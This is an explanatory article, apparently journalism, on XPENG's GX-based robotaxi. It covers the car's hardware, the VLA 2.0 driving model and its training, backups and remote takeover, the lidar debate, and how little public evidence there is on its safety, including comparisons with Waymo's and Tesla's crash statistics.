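The robotaxi is a GX with a different cabin and, most likely, one more computer chip. In May, XPENG (2026) said the robotaxi has four of the company's own Turing AI chips, with a combined peak speed of 3,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), or 750 TOPS per chip. XPENG's "Ultra" consumer cars have 2,250 TOPS, according to Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025), equivalent to three of these chips.

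newmobility.news' *Xpeng rolls first series-produced robotaxi off the line* (2026) reports instead that the consumer GX also has four chips. It may have had in mind the planned "Robo" version for private buyers. Three chips fits the other reports better.

The 3,000 figure is a maximum, and it doesn't show how quickly the car responds, because the chip's speed also depends on its software. *TuringPAI* (2026), a paper by XPENG's foundation model team, gives an example from an older Nvidia chip. The main part of a driving model took 257 milliseconds to run with Nvidia's standard software and 70 milliseconds with XPENG's, even though both used rounded numbers for much of the arithmetic.

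It is less clear which sensors the car has. XPENG describes it as "pure vision", which taken literally means cameras only. But Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025) described a design based on vision and radar, and by October 2026 the press was reporting that radar and ultrasonic sensors back up the cameras. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Ultrasonic sensors, which many cars have for parking, use sound and reach only a few metres.

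All of these reports can be right if "pure vision" refers to the driving model's inputs. The models in XPENG's papers use camera images but no radar data, so the radar could belong to a separate system, such as one for emergency braking. The robotaxi probably carries all three kinds of sensor, but XPENG doesn't explain in its announcements what happens when the radar detects something the driving model missed.

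*X-World* (Zheng, Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating traffic, describes the seven cameras on the cars that gathered XPENG's data. The front has a fisheye camera with a wide view and a narrow one for long range. Each side has two cameras, and one more faces backwards. The robotaxi's layout is probably the same or similar.

The model in XPENG's papers doesn't use high-definition maps, but it still receives navigation instructions like those a driver gets from a phone. It must infer the rest from camera images, including where the lanes run and which traffic light applies to it.

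### From camera image to steering command

The driving model is VLA 2.0, XPENG's second-generation vision-language-action model. XPENG hasn't published the design of the robotaxi's version. The closest published model is TuringPAI-Drive, which XPENG calls VLA 2.0 Lite and built for its older cars with Nvidia chips. The Lite model has about 0.65 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The full model has billions, according to Inside China Auto.

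Imagine that Ms Lin's robotaxi is approaching a junction when a delivery scooter pulls out from between two parked vans. In the Lite model, the process would go like this:

1. Each of the seven cameras supplies its four latest frames, at 12 frames a second. These 28 images span a quarter of a second, so they show which way the scooter is moving, as a single image couldn't.
2. An image encoder turns the pictures into tokens, which are lists of numbers describing small areas of each image.
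3. The encoder condenses the tokens from all four frames into a much shorter set.
4. A small language model, which XPENG has retrained on driving, relates the tokens to one another.
5. A final component produces 72 points, which mark where the car should be over the next six seconds.
6. Control software converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motors.

The car follows only the beginning of this path, because a twelfth of a second later it has a new one.

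Some of XPENG's other models produce a series of accelerations and changes in heading, then calculate the car's positions from them. This makes the models less likely to produce a path that no real car could follow, such as a sudden jump sideways. With 24 steps over six seconds, each step lasts a quarter of a second, so braking at 4 metres per second squared reduces the car's speed by 1 metre per second in each step.

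Much of the engineering goes into keeping the number of tokens down. A standard encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the tokens roughly quadruples the comparisons. *TuringViT* (2026) describes XPENG's alternative, in which five of every six layers use a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and the sixth keeps the full comparison.

The Lite model reduces the number of image tokens further. A common type of encoder cuts an image into squares 16 pixels wide, so a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens. XPENG's version produces 1,024 tokens per frame, or 4,096 for four frames, and passes only about 300 of its condensed tokens to the language model.

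Condensing could throw away something important, such as the scooter's front wheel showing beside a van, but in XPENG's tests performance dropped only slightly on average. *TuringPAI* reports that errors in the predicted path stayed within 1.2% of those without condensing. The share of simulated frames that a collision detector flagged rose from 0.258% to 0.263%. These averages could still hide a larger loss for small or distant objects.

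Older, modular self-driving systems split the job between several programs. One would detect a scooter and draw a box around it, another would predict where the box was going, and a third would plan a path to avoid it. Engineers can test each program separately and, after a near miss, find out whether the car failed to detect the scooter or misjudged its speed. But each program passes on only what its designers thought to include, and a box labelled "scooter" leaves out that the rider is looking at his phone.

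XPENG trains its model as a whole to turn images into a path, so a detail like that can affect the path even if no engineer planned for it. The drawback is that there may be no separate component to inspect when something goes wrong. *X-World* points out that engineers have to judge such a system by how whole drives turn out, and that small errors can build up along the way.

Some vision-language-action models first describe the scene in words, for example "a scooter is pulling out from the left, so slow down", and then act on that description. XPENG says VLA 2.0 skips this step.

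*XCoT-VLA*, another XPENG paper (Yue He, Shaman Tang, Dong Xing and colleagues, 2026), estimates how long the words take to write. It puts a typical description at 40 to 80 tokens. A model running on a powerful data-centre chip needed 279 to 307 milliseconds to write 80 tokens, depending on how much input it had. The car makes 12 decisions a second, so it has only 83 milliseconds for each. The team replaced the description with two to six tokens from a fixed list of intentions, such as "prepare to turn right", "slow down" and "yield to a hazard". Writing six tokens took 39 to 66 milliseconds.

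Reasoning in words still improved the driving. The team compared the models' predictions for lane changes with what human drivers had done. Six seconds ahead, the model with no reasoning step was off to one side by an average of 1.62 metres. Describing the scene in words cut this error to 0.77 metres, and the short tokens cut it to 0.65. So most of the gain came from having a reasoning step at all, and the short tokens mainly added speed. The team also says the model is poor at negotiating with other road users and sensitive to mistakes in reading traffic rules. It is unclear whether the robotaxi uses these tokens.

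Another drawback of leaving out the words is that engineers have no written description to check after a mistake. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, lists interpretability among the advantages of these models, though a description isn't always a faithful account of why the car braked. VLA 2.0 omits the description to respond faster.

### Training on recorded and generated driving

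XPENG trains its models largely by imitation. The model gets the images from a recorded drive and predicts a path, and training adjusts its parameters to bring that path closer to the one the human driver took. The Lite model learned from about 298,000 hours (34 years) of XPENG's recordings, cut into 35 million clips.

In November 2025 XPENG gave a much more impressive figure for VLA 2.0 of nearly 100 million clips, equivalent to 65,000 years of human driving, according to Inside China Auto. The 65,000 years can't be the length of the footage if the clips are about as long as those in XPENG's papers, because 100 million clips of 30 seconds each would last about 95 years. XPENG may have been estimating how long one driver would need to meet as many unusual situations.

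Most driving is uneventful. In the data for *X-World*, the car was driving normally 74.8% of the time and standing still for another 21.0%, which leaves about 4% for everything else, including hard braking. To address this, *X-Foresight* (2026) describes training more often on moments close to strong braking, acceleration or swerving. This should help with the scooter if the human driver braked for it. But a near miss in which nobody reacted would look uneventful by this measure, and the model could learn not to react either.

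XPENG also uses world models, which predict how a scene will develop. *X-World* generates the video that the car's seven cameras would record if it took a given action. In one demonstration, the researchers tested a situation they couldn't safely stage on a real street. They edited a real recording so that a cyclist rode out from behind a black car, and the driving model stopped in time. XPENG uses X-World both to test VLA 2.0 and to train it to recover from mistakes.

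The paper's evidence is mostly selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the simulated traffic behaves unrealistically. The simulator also learned from XPENG's recordings. If overturned lorries are rare in those recordings, both the driving model and its simulator may handle them badly.

Other XPENG researchers want the driving model itself to predict what will happen. *X-Foresight* cites VLA 2.0 as an example of current vision-language-action designs, which it calls "fundamentally reactive" because they don't simulate the future before acting. In Ms Lin's case, a reactive model could brake for a scooter once it appeared but might not slow down for the gap between the vans.

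*X-Mind* (Zhao, Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sketches the next few moments from above before choosing a path. The rough sketches show the road, nearby vehicles, traffic lights and planned route, and a sequence of 12 takes up only 96 tokens. They reduced the average sideways error from 0.24 to 0.18 metres and made the model take about 10% longer to run. Predicting camera images instead made it take 22 times as long and helped less. Engineers could also check whether the sketches include a scooter, for example, which would restore some of the insight they lose when the model doesn't reason in words.

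XPENG published that work in June 2026 and hasn't said whether the cars in Guangzhou use it.

### What does "under 80 milliseconds" include?

XPENG says that leaving out the language step brings the system's response time below 80 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 80 milliseconds and nearly 17 metres in the one second a human driver might take to react.

The car then needs another 20 metres to stop if it slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. On a wet road where it can manage only 4, it needs about 35 metres. When the response time is already this short, recognising danger sooner helps more than computing faster. Halving the response time would save 0.7 metres, while detecting the scooter half a second earlier would save more than 8.

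XPENG hasn't said where the 80 milliseconds start and end. The Lite model's 70 milliseconds, for example, cover only the work of its encoder and language model on the main graphics processor. They leave out preparing the images, moving data, the work of a second processor and the final step that produces the path. The robotaxi's figure may cover more, since XPENG calls it a "system" response time.

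Even a complete figure for computing time would leave out the wait for the next camera frame (up to 83 milliseconds at 12 frames a second) and the time the brakes take to build up force. The model may also need several frames before it responds to the scooter.

### A slower model for harder problems

If police have closed Ms Lin's street and an officer is waving cars through a petrol station, the robotaxi has to interpret an unusual scene and plan several steps ahead, which takes more than fast responses. On 25 November 2026, XPENG announced that the robotaxi would be the first of its cars to get VLT, a reasoning model for complex scenes and planning, IT Home reported. Production cars will get it later.

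VLT stands for "Vision-Language-Thinking". XPENG had already presented the model in November 2025 as part of its humanoid robot IRON.

XPENG (2026) described the wider design in its AI Day announcement. System 0 controls the machine's body, including its power and hardware. System 1 is VLA 2.0, which responds in real time. System 2 is slower and uses a vision-language model to plan tasks and software to track which stage of a task the machine has reached. XPENG doesn't name VLT in the announcement, but the description of System 2 fits it closely.

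If VLT is part of System 2, XPENG has taken language out of the quick decisions and now uses it only for slow ones. This is sensible because a car stopped at a roadblock can take two seconds to work out what to do, which would be too long when reacting to the scooter.

Connecting the two models is the difficult part. VLT might infer that the car should follow the officer's signals through a red light, while VLA 2.0 has learned from thousands of hours of driving to stop at one. XPENG hasn't explained which model takes priority, or whether the cars carrying passengers in November already had VLT.

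### Backups and remote takeover

A human driver can often stop a car after a part fails, but a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has to do so by itself. Global China EV's *Xpeng plans 2026 rollout of three L4 robotaxis using pure-vision ADAS* (2025) lists six systems that have backups in XPENG's design. XPENG hasn't described what the car does when one of these systems fails, so the table shows how such backups usually work.

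| System | A possible failure | What the backup has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A chip overheats | Keep the driving software running, perhaps in a simpler form |
| Vision | Mud covers a front camera | Cover the same area with another camera or sensor |
| Steering | The steering motor stops | Turn the wheels with a second motor |
| Braking | The main brake unit loses pressure | Stop the car with a separate unit |
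| Battery and power supply | The main supply cuts out | Power the computers, steering and brakes until the car has stopped |
| Communications | A mobile network drops out | Keep in touch with remote staff over another connection |

A car running on a backup would normally end the trip by slowing down, pulling over if possible and stopping, because another failure could leave it with no steering or no brakes. It is unclear how far XPENG's car can drive on a backup, or whether it would stop in its lane on an elevated road with no hard shoulder.

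Electrek reports that XPENG calls this an "aviation-grade" design with six layers. The word "layers" is misleading because the six systems do different jobs, so the last one would not necessarily protect Ms Lin if the other five failed. For example, a spare steering motor can't stop a car whose brakes have failed.

Backups like these are normal for robotaxis. AutoTechInsight's *WeRide unveils new production robo-taxi GXR* reports that WeRide's car has them for its chassis, computers and brakes, among other parts. They work very well when failures are independent. If two brake units each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

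A second computer does not correct a mistake by the driving model, because two computers that run the same software on the same images will both miss the same scooter. Low sun can also dazzle two cameras that point the same way. A backup for vision therefore protects much better if it works differently from the main system.

The remaining safeguard is remote staff. 新浪汽车's *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026) reported in August that when XPENG tests with an empty driver's seat, it uses a cloud platform to monitor the cars and take over remotely. XPENG hasn't said whether its staff can steer a car directly over live video or only approve a path for it to drive, or how many cars each person monitors.

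Neither method would be fast enough to save Ms Lin from the scooter. If the video and the reply together take 200 milliseconds to cross the network, a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time, not counting the employee's reaction time. Remote help is useful mainly when the car has already stopped or is moving slowly.

XPENG can also send someone to drive a stranded car away, because its robotaxi keeps the GX's steering wheel. This would be harder with Tesla's Cybercab, which Electrek notes has no driver controls.

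### The dispute over lidar

XPENG argues that driving without lidar or detailed maps lowers costs and makes expansion easier. In July, it quoted its robotaxi head, Candice Yuan, as saying that the model's ability to cope with different environments "significantly reduces the cost and complexity of deployment".

Lidar and high-definition maps are separate choices, although this argument combines them. A company could fit lidar and still do without the maps. Leaving out lidar saves money on every car, whereas leaving out the maps saves the cost of surveying each city's streets and updating the survey after roadworks. The promise of easier expansion is therefore mainly a reason to leave out the maps.

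XPENG hasn't said how much it saves on each car by leaving out lidar. If a set of lidars cost 10,000 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add 2.5% to the starting price of a GX. The saving would add up over thousands of cars, but on each car it would be small compared with a safety operator's wages.

There is also little evidence yet that the robotaxi can move easily between cities. In May 2026 XPENG announced that its test fleet had "fully" verified that VLA 2.0 was capable of L4 driving. According to the same statement, which appears in 新浪汽车's *小鹏:以小鹏GX为原型车的路测车队,已经充分验证第二代VLA具备实现L4 级的自动驾驶能力* (2026), the fleet was small, had been testing for five months and drove only in Guangzhou.

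XPENG has tested its L2 software further afield, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in November began offering public test rides in Paris. This is some evidence that the underlying model can adapt, but an L2 car has a human at the wheel to correct its mistakes. XPENG also described the European work as "localisation testing", which suggests that adapting to a new country still takes some effort.

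*X-World* offers a possible shortcut by restyling Chinese footage to look as if it came from Europe. In the paper's examples, the street looks different but the traffic moves in the same way. A model trained on such clips would learn what a German street looks like, but the drivers in them would still behave as they do in China.

**The case for lidar.** A camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it from clues such as an object's apparent size and how it shifts from one frame to the next. *X-Mind*, a paper by XPENG's researchers, lists "depth ambiguity" among the problems with raw camera images.

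*TuringPAI* reports that the vision model behind the Lite version had an average error of 14.6% when it judged distances in a standard collection of indoor photographs, compared with 38% for the stronger of two public models. An error of 14.6% would place a lorry 50 metres away about 7 metres too near or too far, while lidar can typically measure the same distance to within a few centimetres. The robotaxi should do better than the model did in this test, because it has several cameras, successive frames and probably a larger model.

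Lidar also supplies its own light, so it works at night, and low sun usually affects it less than it affects a camera. It is particularly useful with unusual obstacles. If an overturned lorry lies across the road with its white roof facing the car, a camera-based model trained on few such examples may not treat it as an obstacle. Lidar would detect a solid object 40 metres ahead, and the car could brake without identifying it.

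One argument against lidar is that the car needs good cameras anyway, because heavy rain, fog and spray scatter laser pulses, and lidar can't read the colour of a traffic light. Engineers also have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree. If it always follows the lidar, it may brake hard for a cloud of steam, but if it always follows the cameras, the lidar adds nothing. A company with limited time might reasonably prefer to spend it improving the camera model.

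These are good reasons not to rely on lidar alone, but the car still needs an independent check for when its camera model is wrong. Radar could provide part of that check. It works in darkness and fog and measures speed directly, but it produces a coarser picture than lidar and can struggle to tell a stopped car from a metal sign. It therefore matters whether the robotaxi's radar can apply the brakes by itself. XPENG's papers can't resolve the dispute, because they compare the company's camera models with other camera models.

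CleanTechnica (2026) reported in July on a bill in one US state that would require automated vehicles to use lidar, radar or another sensor in addition to cameras. Road & Track warned that the bill could keep Tesla's automated cars off the state's highways. Radar would meet the requirement, so XPENG's robotaxi might qualify without lidar. The bill would not apply in Guangzhou, but XPENG hopes to take the car abroad, where a regulator could impose the same requirement.

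## What is known about how safe it is?

XPENG has published almost nothing about the robotaxi's safety. It has given a rough count of test rides up to August 2026, but not how far the cars drove, how often somebody had to intervene, or whether any hit anything. The car may be very safe, but people outside the company and the city government have no good way to check. The obvious substitutes, such as the record of XPENG's L2 cars, are poor ones.

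### What XPENG has published

Candice Yuan said in March 2026 that the car had passed a third party's test on a closed site and was now testing on public roads, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. XPENG also released a video of a GX driving around factory grounds without a driver or a map, and stopping to pick up a passenger before continuing. These are reasonable first steps, but a closed site has little of the traffic that makes driving in Guangzhou difficult.

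The evidence from public roads is thinner.

| Measure | What XPENG has published for the robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Rides | More than 2,000 by 24 August; press reports in October put it above 2,200 |
| Distance driven | Nothing |
| Interventions by safety operators | Nothing |
| Remote takeovers | That the platform for them is finished, but no count |
| Collisions | Nothing |
| Rides with an empty driver's seat | That they have begun, but no count |

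The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, monitors harm involving AI. Its *Xpeng Begins Mass Production of AI-Powered Robotaxis in China* (2026) noted in May that nobody had reported any harm from the robotaxi. But XPENG had only just built its first production robotaxi, and employees didn't start riding until July.

In July, XPENG's He Xiaopeng said the company would keep improving safety and the car's handling of unfamiliar situations, according to *Xpeng names its robotaxi Yoyo*. In October he predicted that L4 technology would arrive around the second half of 2028, as IT Home's *何小鹏：L4 技术落地大概在 2028 年下半年* (2026) reports. That is later than XPENG's 2027 target for running robotaxis with no staff on board, but he may have been thinking of L4 in private cars, which have to work in many more places than a taxi in one city.

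### What can 2,200 rides prove?

Suppose that none of the 2,200 rides involved a serious incident. XPENG hasn't said so, but it's the most favourable assumption.

After *n* rides without an incident, the 95% upper limit on the true incident rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were 3/*n*, one would expect three incidents in *n* rides, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. At any higher rate, that chance would be even smaller.

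For 2,200 rides the limit is 3/2,200, or about one serious incident in every 733 rides. If Ms Lin took a robotaxi to work and back, she would take about 500 rides a year, so a clean record over 2,200 rides couldn't rule out her having a serious incident every year and a half.

Safety statistics normally count incidents per distance driven. If the rides averaged 10 km, which is also an assumption, the cars covered 22,000 km, and the record rules out only rates above one incident per 7,300 km.

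Human drivers do far better than that. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 2.34 injury crashes per million km, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. That is one every 427,000 km. An ordinary driver would therefore have had about a 95% chance of getting through 22,000 km without an injury crash. A driver ten times as dangerous would still have had a 60% chance. (These are American rates, and Guangzhou's may be quite different.)

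To show with the same confidence that serious incidents happen less than once per million km, XPENG would need to drive about 3 million km without one. At 10 km a ride, that is 300,000 rides, which would take 18 years at the summer's pace of 45 a day. A fleet of 100 cars could do it in a little over five months if each drove ten hours a day at 18.5 km/h, the average speed for automated vehicles in Guangzhou. A single serious incident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million km.

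Assessing safety for the rarest crashes takes much more driving. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 7.5 million km. To show that it does better, a robotaxi service would have to drive more than 22 million km without such a crash, which would take the same 100 cars over three years.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but XPENG's software changes quickly. According to a machine-written summary attached to Caixin Global's *Xpeng wins permit for robotaxi tests as CEO sees full autonomy* (2026), the new model went through 468 iterations between November 2025 and early March, about four a day. Gasgoo reported that on the August earnings call where XPENG gave the count of 2,000 rides, He announced a major upgrade for the end of the month that would make the on-board model several times larger.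 If the robotaxi received it, most or all of those rides used a model that XPENG has since replaced. The replacement is probably better on average, but an update that fixes one mistake can introduce another.

### The safety operator's part in a clean record

An employee very probably sat at the wheel on every ride in the published count, ready to brake. A record without crashes therefore shows how safe the car is with that employee's help, not how safe it is on its own.

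Suppose the software on its own would crash once every 5,000 km on average, and the operator prevents 19 out of 20 of those crashes. (Both numbers are invented.) Over 22,000 km, the software would make four or five mistakes that could have ended in a crash, but there would be about an 80% chance of no crash. The company could then truthfully report a clean record, even though the cars would crash every 5,000 km without the operator.

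This is why the number of interventions matters so much during testing. That number can overstate the danger, because a cautious operator may brake when the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. Four interventions in 22,000 km would be alarming if they prevented likely collisions, but fairly good news if they only ended awkward pauses behind a parked van.

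The rides XPENG announced in November, with no one in the driver's seat, are better evidence about safety, though staff in another seat or working remotely may still intervene.

### One intervention against seven

XPENG's best-known comparison with a rival is a 49-minute test drive from 2025. He Xiaopeng said XPENG's system needed one human intervention on the route, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), an L2 system despite its name, needed seven. *Chinese EV Maker XPENG Unveils Robotaxis, Robots, and Flying Cars* (Ticong, 2025) relays his account from the South China Morning Post.

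The gap is some evidence that one system is better than the other. If they were equally good and each intervention were independent, eight interventions would split this unevenly only about 7% of the time. But XPENG ran the test itself and could have chosen streets it knew its software handles well.

One intervention in 49 minutes is also a poor result for a robotaxi. At a city speed of 25 km/h, the car would have covered about 20 km. In Guangzhou's 2025 results, several models averaged more than 10,000 km between takeovers or disengagements, which is 500 times as far. However, the test was of driver assistance, and XPENG's software has surely improved since then. The result mainly shows that both L2 systems needed a driver.

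XPENG later published a video of another contest, in which an XPENG P7 needed two takeovers and a Tesla Model 3 needed seven. Stocktwits' *XPENG Declares VLA 2.0 Superior To Tesla’s FSD In Dramatic Real-World Test* identifies the testers as the car vlogger Rich Rebuilds and a collaborator. A test by outsiders is better evidence than an internal one, but XPENG chose to publish this video, and companies rarely publish tests that their products lose.

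Journalists who have tried VLA 2.0 in Beijing were mostly impressed. ArenaEV's *XPeng VLA 2.0 review* describes a 40-minute first drive with no interventions. Electrek's reporter drove for about as long and thought the system felt like Tesla's FSD, although he nearly braked when it pushed into a gap in traffic. These drives are good evidence of how the car behaves in ordinary traffic, but they are far too short to reveal rare mistakes. A system that needed an intervention every 1,000 km, on average, would complete a drive like this without one about 98% of the time.

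### The record of XPENG's L2 cars

XPENG has sold hundreds of thousands of cars with L2 driver assistance, so their record should contain much more evidence. But most of the figures XPENG has published from that record either give relative changes or measure something other than safety.

In November 2026 He Xiaopeng said the average insurance-claim rate of XPENG's cars had fallen 13.93% since VLA 2.0 came out, according to IT Home's *小鹏 AEX360 全向主动避险技术发布* (2026). This is the most useful of the figures because insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately. But XPENG gave no starting rate, the rate probably covers human driving as well, and it could have fallen because of the season or a change in who buys the cars.

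IT Home's *小鹏第二代 VLA Lite 蒸馏版 12 月开启双 Orin-X 车型首批推送* (2026) also reports the company's claim that, after two months, drivers using a lighter version of VLA 2.0 took control 28% less often per 100 km on minor roads. That could mean a fall from ten takeovers per 100 km to about seven, or from one to about 0.7. Even the lower rate would be far too high for L4 use.

MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina* repeats XPENG's claim that VLA 2.0 brakes sharply 99% less often than the previous system. Fewer needless stops make the ride more comfortable and reduce rear-end collisions. But some hard braking is necessary, so the figure measures comfort as much as safety.

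XPENG issued its first "Intelligent Driving Report" on VLA 2.0 in April. XPENG's *AI Transforms the World* (2026) lists the report's main findings as 98% satisfaction among people who tried the system at showrooms, daily use by 98.52% of new owners in their first week, and a 118% monthly rise in orders for the Ultra cars. These are sales figures, and customers can be very satisfied with a system that has a rare, dangerous fault because almost none of them will encounter it.

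**Crashes and investigations.** On 18 April 2026, an XPENG P7+ was travelling at 37 km/h with driver assistance on in Dali, in south-western China, when its emergency braking stopped it abruptly. The car behind ran into it, but nobody was hurt. The owner checked the video and concluded that the car had mistaken a street lamp's reflection for an obstacle, according to 林, in *路燈倒影誤當障礙物 小鵬P7+智駕觸發AEB急煞致追尾 官方致歉*. XPENG blamed interference from an "irregular target" on the right, apologised and promised to improve the software. The owner said the company had offered him a child seat and advised him to switch off the braking function for now.

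It is unclear whether that car was running VLA 2.0, which XPENG had begun to roll out a month earlier. The mistake would matter on a robotaxi too, whichever software caused it. The owner, who was at the wheel, said the car braked too quickly for him to take over.

In a much worse crash in Ningbo, eastern China, in August 2022, a P7 hit a broken-down car in its lane and killed a person standing behind it. Shine's *XPeng cooperating with probe after fatal car crash* reports that the driver was using lane centring at 80 km/h, and that he said no warning had sounded and admitted being distracted. But Lianhe Zaobao traces the claim about lane centring to chat messages circulating online. The police opened an investigation, but its outcome is unclear. XPENG has since replaced its driving software, so the crash is weak evidence about VLA 2.0.

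Other incidents have little to do with the driving software. Tiền Phong's *Ô tô tông nát đầu nhưng túi khí không bung* reports that an XPENG X9 hit a kerb, a tree and a pole in October 2026 without its airbags opening, and that XPENG, citing its data, says a human was driving. XPENG had recalled 33,473 X9s in July because their front air springs could leak in hot, humid weather, which Guangzhou has for much of the year. It's unclear whether the GX uses the same part.

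A handful of crashes isn't enough to tell whether XPENG's L2 cars are safer than others. That comparison requires a record of every crash and the distance driven with the system on, and XPENG has published neither.

### Why good driver assistance isn't enough

XPENG uses VLA 2.0 in both its L2 cars and its robotaxi, so good results in one are some evidence about the other. But even an excellent L2 record wouldn't establish that the robotaxi is safe.

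If Ms Lin drives her own car 20 km a day and it makes a mistake that she has to correct once every 1,000 km, this happens about every seven weeks, and she will probably say that the car drives itself. A fleet of 100 robotaxis covering 18,500 km a day would make the same mistake 18 or 19 times a day, with nobody at the wheel to correct it.

Drivers also choose when to use driver assistance. Brian Gu told CNA that XPENG's systems were on for nearly 60% of the distance its cars travelled. Drivers covered the rest themselves, which may well include many of the hardest streets, the worst weather and the tricky last hundred metres to the door. A robotaxi can avoid some of this by staying within its operating conditions, but it can't hand over to Ms Lin when a street looks difficult.

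Driver assistance leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, as a fatal crash in Jiangxi province in October 2025 showed. The driver of a Changan, a rival make, switched on driver assistance at night and took his hands off the wheel. Less than a minute later the car hit a lorry that had broken down in the left lane, killing all three people in the car. The official inquiry blamed faults by the lorry's driver but also found the distracted car driver directly responsible, according to Global Times' *Fatal expressway crash involving assisted-driving system sparks debate over driver responsibility*. In a robotaxi, the driving system alone would have to recognise the lorry.

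Gu made much the same distinction himself, telling CNA that robotaxis must meet a higher bar and handle unexpected situations without a driver.

### What other operators publish

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 436 million km) with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.42 injury crashes per million km, compared with an estimated 2.34 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

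| System | Latest figure | Who was driving | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, by its own count | 0.42 injury crashes per million km, over 436 million km | Software | 2.34, Waymo's estimate for the same areas |
| Waymo, by the insurers' institute's count | 0.80 crashes per million km, over about 80 million km | Software | 2.52 for drivers in the areas concerned |
| Tesla robotaxi | About 5 million km with nobody at the wheel | Software | Too little distance to judge serious crashes |
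| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | One serious collision per 9.7 million km in North America | Software and a human together | Not comparable with a robotaxi |

The comparison with human drivers depends on how the human injury rate is calculated. Waymo starts with police reports from the places where its cars drive, leaves out motorways and adjusts for the mix of streets. Waymo has to report its own minor crashes, but people don't report all of theirs to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure by 32%, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts for part of the gap. Waymo's cars also often drive empty between fares, when there is no passenger who could be injured.

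The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers using driving from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, which the table converts to kilometres. The IIHS's human rate for *all* crashes that people would probably report is barely higher than the human rate Waymo uses for injury crashes alone, so the two comparisons have very different baselines. Their injury results are still close, with the IIHS finding a reduction of 81%. This agreement makes the result much more convincing than Waymo's own count alone.

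In Austin, Texas, however, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also question Waymo's overall advantage. They say much of it may come from modern emergency braking, because the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. That objection matters less to Ms Lin if she would otherwise take an ordinary taxi. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall crash figures can work as publicity and play down traffic jams and minor incidents. His concern is especially relevant in China, because crash rates could miss an event like the Wuhan stoppage almost entirely.

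Tesla Mag reports that Tesla's robotaxis have covered more than 3.1 million miles (about 5 million km) with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers average 7.5 million km between serious crashes on Waymo's figures, so even a perfect record over Tesla's distance wouldn't show that its robotaxis have fewer serious crashes than people do. Tesla's better-known figure, one serious collision per 9.7 million km, comes from private cars whose owners are supposed to be ready to take over. It also uses Tesla's own definition of a serious collision, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's figures.

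It is unclear how often Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide robotaxis crash compared with human drivers in Chinese cities. Global Times, for instance, reported in November on Baidu's and Pony.ai's expansion abroad but gave no crash rates. Those rates would be the most useful comparison for XPENG because the companies operate in the same kind of traffic.

NIO, a rival Chinese maker of L2 cars, releases more safety data than XPENG. According to IT Home, NIO's chief executive, Li Bin, said in October that drivers had covered 9.14 billion km in 112 million hours with its driver assistance on, and that the average safe distance was eight times as long as with a human driving alone. He also cited data from four insurers, in which accident losses fell by more than 30%.

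Dividing NIO's distance by its hours gives an average speed of 82 km/h, so most of the distance was probably on motorways, which usually have fewer crashes per kilometre. If the human figure includes a lot of city driving, part of the eightfold difference comes from the type of road, and the multiple is a misleading measure of safety.

### Does data from customers' cars shorten the testing?

XPENG argues that its large consumer business gives it a head start. According to IT Home, the company says the models, data, on-board computing and engineering from its mass-produced cars enabled it to go from road tests with someone at the wheel to tests with an empty driver's seat in eight months. XPENG also says a carmaker with its own software and chips can start delivering vehicles in large numbers as soon as the technology is proven.

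Part of this is very plausible. The 429,400 cars XPENG delivered in 2025 would cover about 5 billion km a year if each drove 12,000 km. With driver assistance on for 60% of that distance, they would cover more than 8 million km a day with it, so the fleet would encounter a one-in-a-million-km situation several times a day. A hundred robotaxis might take almost two months to encounter one. XPENG can use these situations to find its model's weaknesses and train the model to do better.

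Testing has to measure how often the finished robotaxi still makes mistakes, as well as find and fix them. Customers' cars help much less with measuring, partly because their owners prevent many of the crashes that XPENG would need to count. The robotaxi also has more computing power and backup systems than those cars, and it has to do things that an owner usually does, such as choosing a safe place to let Ms Lin out.

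The eight months are weak evidence that customers' data shorten the work, because they show only when XPENG felt ready and the city agreed. The company was already developing driver assistance for its customers when it planned its G9 robotaxi for 2023, and that didn't quickly lead to a robotaxi business. XPENG could make a much stronger case by publishing the robotaxi's intervention rate for each month. If customers' data do shorten the work, the rate should have fallen unusually fast for the distance the test cars drove.

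For now, it's reasonable to think that the data helped XPENG build a good driving model sooner. But the data don't reduce the 3 million km in the earlier calculation by much.

### What would allow an outside judgement?

An outsider would need a fairly short list of data:

- the distance driven with passengers, separating trips with an operator at the wheel from those with an empty driver's seat
- every collision, including minor ones, with its severity and a short description
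- interventions and remote takeovers, with an estimate of how many prevented a crash
- the number of times cars stopped and blocked traffic, and for how long
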